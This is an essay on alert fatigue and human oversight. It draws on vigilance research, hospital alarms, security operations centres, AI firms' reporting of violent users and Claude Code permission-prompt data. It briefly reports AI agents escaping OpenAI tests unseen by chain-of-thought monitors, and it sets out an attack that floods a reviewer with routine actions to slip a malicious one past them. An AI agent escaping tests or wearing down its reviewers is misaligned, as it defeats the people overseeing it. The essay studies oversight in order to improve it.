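AI companies currently look more like the banks that report too little. OpenAI makes far too few referrals for each additional one to make the others less useful. None of the laws in the table fines OpenAI for failing to report a user's violent plans.

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could change that. If courts hold OpenAI liable for not calling the police, damages will work like the fines in the model, and for a mass shooting they would far exceed $178,000 per missed case. A company would also struggle to hide a failure to report, because police investigating an attack usually examine the attacker's devices. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, predicts that a statutory duty would also push companies to err on the side of reporting. A critical opinion piece in The Epoch Times argues that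 even the Canadian bill would have this effect, since its duties are vague and its penalties reach 3% of global revenue.

However, Takáts's model assumes that a bank cannot pass on what it knows and that nobody can check its judgement afterwards. This important assumption fits AI companies badly. An AI company can send the police the conversation, its reviewers' reasons and an urgency rating. The police could then put the 108 users ahead of the 892 even if the company had referred all of them. A court can reread the logs and judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, so the law could penalise careless review instead of every wrong prediction. But Takáts warns that although US regulators officially fine banks for poor procedures, in practice they judge those procedures by whether the bank reported what looks suspicious in hindsight.

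When a company reports more flags, someone still has to read them. If the invented chatbot company sent every flag to the police, they would receive about 10,000 conversations a day, of which 90 would be real. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

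False referrals may also drive users to a competitor if they fear the police will read their chats. Takáts's fines leave out this loss of users, which discourages reporting a little like his reporting fee does. A law that bound every company equally would weaken this effect, because users would have nowhere more private to go, except perhaps to models they run on their own computers.

CIGI's main objection to a duty to report is that companies lack the context to judge a threat. But the police may have that context, as they did in Tumbler Ridge, which is a reason to refer some uncertain cases. A sensible duty would therefore set a standard somewhat below "credible and imminent", require the company to send the relevant messages with its reasons for reporting them, and keep the penalty for an honest misjudgement small.

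## What do repeated false alarms do to the people who answer them?

Psychologists have had good evidence since the 1940s that people don't judge the hundredth alert of the day as well as the first, and that their judgment also depends on whether recent alerts were real or false. The staffing figures above don't account for either effect.

"Alert fatigue" covers at least four separate effects. People lose trust in an alarm that is often false, their attention declines over a long watch, they miss things that rarely appear, and they rely too much on a machine that is usually right. Only the loss of trust is a reaction to false alarms. People's attention declines and they miss rare things even when they watch a screen that has no alarm.

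### Crying wolf

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms reduce trust in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they were about to get an electric shock, called it off, and later warned them again. Their fear, which he measured by heart rate and other signs, was weaker the second time.

A person can feel less afraid of an alarm and still answer it, so Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, counted how often people answered alarms. They sounded alarms while 138 students worked on a demanding coordination task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

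Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms look alike. If a quarter of them are real, someone who answers a random quarter catches only a quarter of the real ones, and three quarters of the answers are still wasted. When every alert is equally likely to be real, the earlier rule for deciding whether an alert is worth reviewing treats them all the same, so the best policy is to read every alert or none. The minority who went to extremes therefore had the right kind of strategy, though some may have chosen the wrong extreme.

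At the invented chatbot company, 90 of the 10,090 daily alerts are real. If reviewers opened only that share of alerts, they would open about 90 a day and, on average, find less than one real case. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms anywhere near this unreliable. A manager would soon notice a reviewer who skipped 99% of the queue, but would find it much harder to notice one who opened every alert and spent ten seconds instead of ten minutes on most of them.

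### A long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay by radar missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of its movements were signals that the volunteer had to report.

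*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Later experiments with other tasks found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break completely restored volunteers' performance, and that a telephone message urging them to try harder also improved it sharply. Telling them in advance to expect more signals at a certain point made no difference.

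Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Volunteers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but want more certainty before they report it. The National Academies chapter favours the second explanation for most tasks. People may become more cautious as they learn how rare the signals are. But *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes two papers from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions, and the dispute has continued since. The review also raises the simpler possibility that people stop looking for a while.

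A reviewer who is cautious about escalating notices the worrying message and closes the case anyway. A company could correct that by lowering the standard for escalation, but that wouldn't help if the reviewer has stopped reading the messages.

Watching Mackworth's clock is also very different from reviewing a flagged conversation, which varies and takes some thought. In several experiments with complicated displays, volunteers showed little or no decline over hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Watching the clock is closer to supervising an AI agent as one routine command after another scrolls past.

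### Things that rarely appear

People also miss rare things in short tasks. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

One reason people wrongly answer "no" is haste. When "no" is nearly always the right answer, they get used to giving it quickly. In some searches they catch most of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer, so they must have seen more than their first answer suggested.

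The effect seems to get worse as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise because players had little practice with them.

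The relevant rate for reviewers is the share of alerts that are real. At the invented company that is about 1 in 110, close to Wolfe's 1% condition. If reviewers there also missed 30% of real cases, they would find 63 of the 90 each day, and the review cost per case found would rise from about $1,120 to $1,600. Searching a picture is different from reading a conversation, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

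The results from the game also suggest that a review team's average accuracy would be a poor measure of how well it handles rare cases. A reviewer may see threats of violence every day and recognise them well, but see an AI agent tampering with its own logs only once a year.

### Trusting the machine's silence

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on over-reliance in 1993. Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

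So people stopped checking when they were busy and the machine behaved consistently. This need not be laziness, since a person with three tasks has good reason to look least often at the one a machine handles well, even though this lets the machine's mistakes through. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, sensibly call operators' over-reliance "apparent".

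People can trust a machine too much, which is over-reliance, or too little, as when it cries wolf. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* helps explain both problems by separating compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they show that an alarm may mean nothing, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they show that silence may not be safe.

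*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the reading left its safe range. The reading did so in 40 of 80 trials. Some students worked alone, and others had an automatic aid that spoke when it detected an out-of-range reading.

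| Aid | Real failures announced | False alarms | Average time to respond to a failure* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |

*With an aid, only failures that it announced.

Students whose aid missed most failures still responded at once to its alarms, because those alarms were always correct. False alarms made students slower to respond than those with no aid at all. These students still responded to 93% of the real alarms, and the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted about a third of the false alarms.

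False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Their joystick work suffered even in those periods, which suggests they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think false alarms may be so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole system is bad. With only about eight students in each group, the exact times are unreliable, but the difference between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds is large.

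A second experiment makes noticeability a less likely explanation. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred pictures. Before each picture, a red or green signal indicated whether the digit was there. Afterwards the students learned whether they had answered correctly, so wrong red signals and wrong green signals were equally noticeable. The accuracy of the green signals still had no measurable effect on compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red signals were correct, the students stopped relying on the green ones, which were correct 90% of the time. Every group would have done better on average by always copying the signal.

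The evidence on how false alarms affect people's other work is less consistent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that as false alerts became more common, student pilots in a simulated cockpit complied less but did better at their main task of flying. Ignoring an unreliable alarm leaves people more time for other tasks.

Staff at a chatbot company have little choice about reliance. Nobody can read ten million conversations, so they have to treat the unflagged ones as safe even if they have lost faith in the monitor. False positives therefore do harm mainly by reducing compliance, the staff's willingness to act on alerts. Staff who run AI agents have more freedom to check for themselves, but they first need to know whether a lack of alerts means that the monitor found nothing or that it wasn't running. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors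 did not run on the tests from which its agents escaped, so the absence of alerts was no evidence that the agents were behaving.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Evidence from air traffic control suggests that false alarms don't always destroy trust. Controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009). Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one or respond late, and they did not let aircraft get too close more often.

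The most likely explanation is that the controllers did not depend on the alert. They were already watching the same aircraft on radar, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so a false alert required only a glance at the screen. Some false alerts may also have been reasonable mistakes, such as when two aircraft were converging but one was about to turn.

Counting ignored alerts is complicated because an alert can need no response if the controller has already dealt with the problem or the problem has gone away. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers made no response to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of responses to estimate that 62% of conflict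 alerts for aircraft at cruising altitudes were a nuisance.

The study by Wickens and colleagues included only about 260 true alerts, or roughly 50 per facility, which is too few to rule out a small effect of false alerts. Differences in traffic or staff between facilities could also hide an effect. In the study, 47% of alerts were false, which is probably a lower share than AI reviewers face. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, warns that controllers may start to disregard alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

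Most people who read AI alerts start with less information than the controllers. A reviewer has usually not seen the conversation before the flag arrives, and a responder paged at 3 a.m. has not been following the agent's work. They have to gather evidence that a controller already has, and they are less willing to make that effort if the last twenty alerts were false.

### What Claude Code's users approve

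Someone using an AI agent is closer to a controller, because they gave it the task and can watch it work. Yet some of the clearest evidence of people approving things they shouldn't comes from permission prompts.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the share of prompts refused had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed.

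A user can approve almost every request and still be paying attention. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 5 of the requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses those 5 and another 25 that are harmless but unwanted, while a careless user refuses 30 at random, probably including none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of the requests, so we need to know which ones they refused to tell them apart.

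Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they don't click "yes" to everything. But people reject a plan because they want something else, and the plan may be safe, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger. A plan also appears once, at a natural pause, and is usually easier to judge than a line of code.

The test with planted commands avoids the problem because the right answer is known. Paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop seems to reflect either a loss of trust in the prompts after repeated false alarms or a decline in attention.

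However, even the freshest testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, which fatigue within the session can't explain. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, some may not have cared what happened to a test computer, and some probably brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. If every tester had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have refused about 17% of the dangerous commands overall instead of 13.6%.

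The drop may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Only testers who went through many prompts could see it after the fiftieth prompt, and people who click quickly go through more prompts. Those people might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

The testers would have added little to the automatic classifier. It let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5%. That is well below their overall rate, so the commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to spot. A person who saw only a few difficult commands might pay more attention, but we can't tell from this test.

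Many users turn the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that these users won't see the next real warning.

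New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's analysis, says that users with around ten sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

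This is plausible, and experienced users would then be more like the controllers, who followed events themselves instead of waiting for an alert. But an interruption may only mean that Claude was slow or had misunderstood the task. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can also do more in each turn, so interrupting 9% of turns could mean fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% did before. And stepping in afterwards works only if the damage can be undone, and a deleted database may not be recoverable.

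### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people get worse as requests pile up, asking them about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a model. A "guard", which is a program that scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

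r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, which he had chosen because they were hard to judge and had labelled by hand. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed.

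| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose a guard monitors 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the guard escalates every action, the reviewer's average reliability is about 56%, so the reviewer catches five or six of the dangerous ones. If the guard escalates only the 40 riskiest, including 9 of the dangerous ones, average reliability rises to 94% and the reviewer catches eight or nine. One dangerous action runs without review, but the reviewer catches about three more of the other nine.

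The result depends on the guard as well as on fatigue. If the guard could not tell safe actions from dangerous ones and picked 40 at random, only about 4 of them would be dangerous, and the reviewer would catch fewer dangerous actions than with full escalation. In this model a tired reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, so more review always helps unless the guard is good at choosing what to leave out. A company with a poor guard therefore can't use this model to justify showing people fewer alerts.

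Turan also considers an attacker who hides one malicious action among many routine ones to wear the reviewer down. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 of these actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates only 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100. At either rate, the attacker eventually succeeds by adding more routine actions.

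Turan states plainly that all of this comes from a model, not a study of people. He assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and he credits earlier researchers with the idea that reviewers tire. Two thirds of the actions he used were ones a person ought to approve or block, whereas most real permission prompts are harmless. Even deciding which actions are dangerous was difficult. Three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately. The most relaxed one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe.

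Other evidence conflicts with the curve. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, while the model's reviewer begins at 100%. The model's reviewer also never recovers, but Mackworth's volunteers performed as well as they had at the start after half an hour's rest. Turan proposes to fit the curve to real reviewers next. That study would need to put dangerous actions at random points in the reviewers' queues to distinguish people who have grown tired from people who were clicking quickly from the start.

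## What have hospitals learned from alarms that nobody answers?

Researchers studying nurses have already made some of the measurements that Turan's model of a tiring reviewer lacks. Bedside monitors track a patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood oxygen, and log every alarm to the second. Researchers can film the room to see when a nurse comes in, and the patient's condition usually soon shows whether the alarm mattered.

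### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients, whose bedside monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most only put a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

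Four nurses with doctoral training then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. If the alarm was for a stopped heart, for example, they looked for a matching drop in blood pressure and for heartbeats in seven electrical recordings of the heart. When pairs of them judged the same 300 alarms separately, they agreed on 95%.

A single patient with an unusually weak signal produced 45% of the alarms checked, which heavily influenced the overall false-alarm rate of 88.8%. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

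Many of the causes were mundane. Toothbrushing can look like a deadly heart rhythm on some recordings. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one recording clearly showed a heartbeat, so the device's own data already contained evidence that the alarm was wrong. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the device produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

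Even the correct alarms seldom required treatment. The nurses confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, but 334 of them came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The hospital's head of heart-rhythm care wanted staff to document any episode of at least ten seconds, which would make 25 alarms actionable instead of 12. The number of actionable alarms depends partly on which episodes a hospital decides to act on.

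Alarms can also stay in use after the reason for them is gone. The most common alarm, with 854,901 in the month, was for premature heartbeats. In the 1960s doctors thought these beats led to deadly rhythms and treated them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found more deaths among patients who took the drugs than among those on a placebo. Yet about 25 years later the devices were still reporting the beats, though silently at this hospital. AI companies face the same problem when they change their rules on what a model may do but leave an old monitor running.

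Drew and colleagues checked only the alarms, so their study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the devices missed. Other hospitals have had somewhat better results. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues found that the share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%. The invented chatbot company, where 0.9% of alerts are real, would be near the bottom of that range.

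### How quickly nurses respond

Christopher Bonafide, a doctor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, led two studies that filmed nurses at work. The first, from 2015, covered 210 hours and 5,070 alarms. According to Paine and colleagues, whose review Bonafide co-wrote, 13% of the alarms in intensive care were actionable, compared with 1% on an ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond when they had heard more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

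The second study, published in 2017, filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. It matched the video to the alarm log and timed how long a nurse outside the room took to respond. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one for every 11 hours of film. The statistically adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists what made nurses faster or slower.

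| Nurses responded faster when | Median, minutes | Median otherwise, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| The child was on the complex-care service | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| No family was in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 |

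Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered the 50 actionable alarms in under a minute on average. A child whose heart has stopped can't wait ten minutes, but the alarms that nurses were slow to answer were mostly ones that could wait.

Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use rules of thumb to estimate how likely an alarm is to mean that a life is in danger. The table supports this, because a nurse who knows that a child is fragile, or has already had to step in once, has good reason to hurry. Nurses took longer when family was there, perhaps because a parent at the bedside can call for help. This may not hold everywhere. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes a newborn unit where many nurses reported responding faster with parents in the room.

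Fifty alarms are too few to show how often nurses guess wrong, and an average of under a minute could include one disastrous delay. The 50 may also underrepresent the alarms that nurses neglected, if the researchers counted an alarm as actionable partly because a nurse acted on it.

HealthDay also reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, meaning that the child's heart rate or oxygen level had crossed the limit. Unlike San Francisco's arrhythmia alarms, which were mostly false, Philadelphia's were mostly true but unnecessary. Better sensors would have helped the San Francisco hospital much more than the Philadelphia one, which needed to reconsider what its devices should report.

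### Do useless alarms cause the delay?

The 2015 result looks like the cry-wolf effect, but it could have other causes. A restless child sets off many harmless alarms, and a nurse who knows this may sensibly finish another task first. A busy two hours will also produce more alarms and leave the nurse less time to answer them. If either explains the delay, silencing the useless alarms might not make nurses respond faster.

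Later evidence from the same hospital gives less support to the cry-wolf explanation. In the 2017 study, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no measurable effect on how quickly nurses responded. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift, but that could be ordinary tiredness.

Only one other study that Paine and colleagues reviewed tested the relationship. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest. They found no link between response time and the number of false alarms, which suggests that nurses were slower more because they had too much to do than because they had lost trust in the device.

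A large recent study also found that more frequent alarms barely slowed responses to urgent ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. The researchers estimated that it took 128 more alarms an hour to delay high-severity confirmations by one second, but only about five more to delay low-severity ones by the same amount. Staff under pressure apparently let the less urgent alarms wait. However, a nurse can silence an alarm without thinking about it, so a confirmation doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

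None of this rules out harm that builds up over years. In the Philadelphia study, more experienced nurses took twice as long to respond to alarms as those in their first year. They may have become numb to alarms or learned which ones can wait, but 50 actionable alarms are too few to tell. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a recent scoping review, also reports delayed responses and finds that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms.

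To settle the question, researchers would have to give some randomly chosen nurses fewer useless alarms and see whether they answered the important ones sooner. This would be expensive because important alarms are rare. The newborn study cites an estimate of more than $300 to record and analyse each hour of video. At that price, the Philadelphia researchers would have spent about $3,300 per actionable alarm they observed.

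### Warnings that doctors click away

Doctors also get alerts as text on a screen. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software compares the order with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, which means dismissing it and keeping the order as written.

Doctors override most warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues that found override rates between 49% and 96%. The more recent *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that rates can still exceed 90% and argues that overriding becomes a habit, so doctors also miss the warnings that matter.

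But overriding an alert can be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, but the software doesn't use that history. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician accepted a drug interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 warnings (7.3%) were clinically relevant when checked against patients' medical records. The researchers had picked drugs whose warnings doctors often override, so the relevant share of all warnings is probably higher. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the warnings in the sample. Even if all 28 relevant warnings were among these, doctors had accepted at least 154 irrelevant ones. A hospital that only tried to lower its override rate could therefore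 increase the number of wrong decisions.

Ancker and colleagues tried to find out why clinicians dismiss alerts. Clinicians may have too much to take in and be unable to pick out what matters (overload), or they may have grown used to seeing the same alert (desensitization). Overload calls for fewer alerts, while desensitization might call for changing how alerts look.

The researchers used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians had received about 326,000 drug warnings and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings. That rate had little room to fall, so the reminders are more informative. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders.

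Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when more appeared at each visit and when more of them were repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept a reminder. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. After overriding a reminder the first time, clinicians overrode its later appearances 88% of the time. For drug warnings, the figure was 99.9%.

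The 30% drop may have less to do with fatigue than it seems. Suppose a doctor has time to act on only one reminder per visit. If the number of reminders rises from three to four, the acceptance rate falls from one in three to one in four, a 25% drop, even though the doctor is just as attentive and acts on just as many reminders. The yearly totals are also a crude measure of workload because they lump calm days together with frantic ones.

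Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by checking whether acceptance of six new reminders fell after an early peak. It fell for only one, about flu vaccination for people over 65, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is weak evidence against desensitization, because the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year and may have been numb to new ones from the start. But in an earlier experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

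Asking staff whether they feel fatigued is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some clinicians reported less fatigue from alerts that weren't very useful. One said staff didn't rely on them, so "there's no fatigue involved". An AI company that surveyed its reviewers could get the same reassuring answer from people who had stopped paying attention.

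### Counting the deaths

Patients have died because staff missed alarms. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes a 60-year-old man who was in intensive care with a head injury in 2010. Alarms went off when his heart raced and his blood oxygen fell, but staff responded only after about an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

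The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database contained 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010.

Hospitals' reports of such events to the Joint Commission are mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns against using the count to infer how common the events are or whether they are increasing. The true number is probably much higher. Nobody knows how many alarms staff missed without consequences, because hospitals have little reason to report those.

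Not all of these deaths are due to fatigue. The Joint Commission names fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but in 36 of the 98 events someone had wrongly turned an alarm off, in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25 staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere they needed to. (An event can have several causes.) Someone may turn an alarm off because of fatigue, but a nurse who is out of earshot may be alert. Investigators who already know that the patient died may also be too quick to blame the nurse's inattention.

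### What a reviewer never finds out

A nurse who doubts an alarm can walk to the bed and look at the patient, and usually knows within minutes whether the alarm was right. Over a few months, this happens often enough for the nurse to learn which alarms matter. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia interprets its nurses' quick responses to actionable alarms as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms were actionable.

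Someone who reviews conversations for an AI company gets little chance to develop that skill. After the reviewer closes a flag on a violent message, the company can't tell whether the user was harmless, gave up a real plan, or carried on with another company's chatbot. If the company acts on the flag instead, and the police visit the user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary.

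Reviewers rarely learn of their mistakes, even if they make many. At the invented chatbot company, each reviewer reads 36 alerts a day and sees a real one about every three days. Suppose the reviewer wrongly closes 30% of the real ones, or about one every ten working days. If one in 100 of those mistakes leads to harm that someone traces back to the conversation, the reviewer will learn of a mistake about once every four years, and until then nearly every closed alert will seem to have been closed correctly.

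It also makes precision harder to measure. Drew and colleagues could check an alarm for a stopped heart against the patient's blood pressure, separate evidence of the same event. A company can ask a second reviewer to read the same conversation, but both reviewers could be wrong about what the user intends, so 95% agreement would be much weaker evidence of accuracy there than it was in San Francisco.

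The hospital findings about repeated alerts should be applied to AI with care. A doctor learns nothing new from a tenth warning about a drug that a patient tolerates, so hospitals lose little by dropping it. But repeated flags on one AI user may themselves be a warning, as they were in the Raines' account. An AI company that combined those flags into one case to reduce its reviewers' workload would still need to show the reviewers how the number of flags was changing.

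The quick response to urgent alarms may not carry over well to AI monitoring either. Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, presumably because the alarm identified a condition they knew could kill within minutes. A reviewer can't tell from a monitor's score of 0.86 on a conversation what will happen if nobody acts, or how soon.

Alerts about AI agents are closer to the hospital case, because an agent's actions leave records that a responder can check, much as a nurse looks at a patient. One such record is the list of administrators on OpenAI's Artifactory server.

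## What have security teams learned about sorting alerts?

Companies were checking records like that list of administrators long before they had AI agents. Large organisations usually give the work to a security operations centre, an in-house or hired team that watches their computers and networks for break-ins, typically at all hours. Researchers have interviewed the staff of these centres, taken jobs alongside them and counted their alerts.

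### From the tool to the specialist

Some alerts come from intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with signatures, or patterns typical of known attacks. Others come from tools that watch individual computers or read their logs. Central software collects the results and applies rules that combine them. One failed login means little, but a rule can raise an alert when a hundred failed logins come just before a successful one.

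Analysts then sort the alerts. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, by Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, describes a corporate centre where one of their students worked as an analyst. The centre had 20 first-line analysts and two senior ones to monitor about 350,000 devices. A first-line analyst had three minutes for each alert, compared with the ten minutes assumed above for a chatbot company's reviewers. Alerts that needed longer went into a second queue, where a colleague examined them in more depth. The two analysts swapped roles every two hours. The senior analysts took the harder cases, and a separate incident team took the most serious ones. That team could copy a computer's memory to study the malicious software on it.

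The centre tested each new source of alerts in a separate queue before adding it to the main one. It judged a source more by whether its alerts were actionable than by the sensor's accuracy, reasoning that no sensor is accurate enough.

### What "99% false positives" means

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed.

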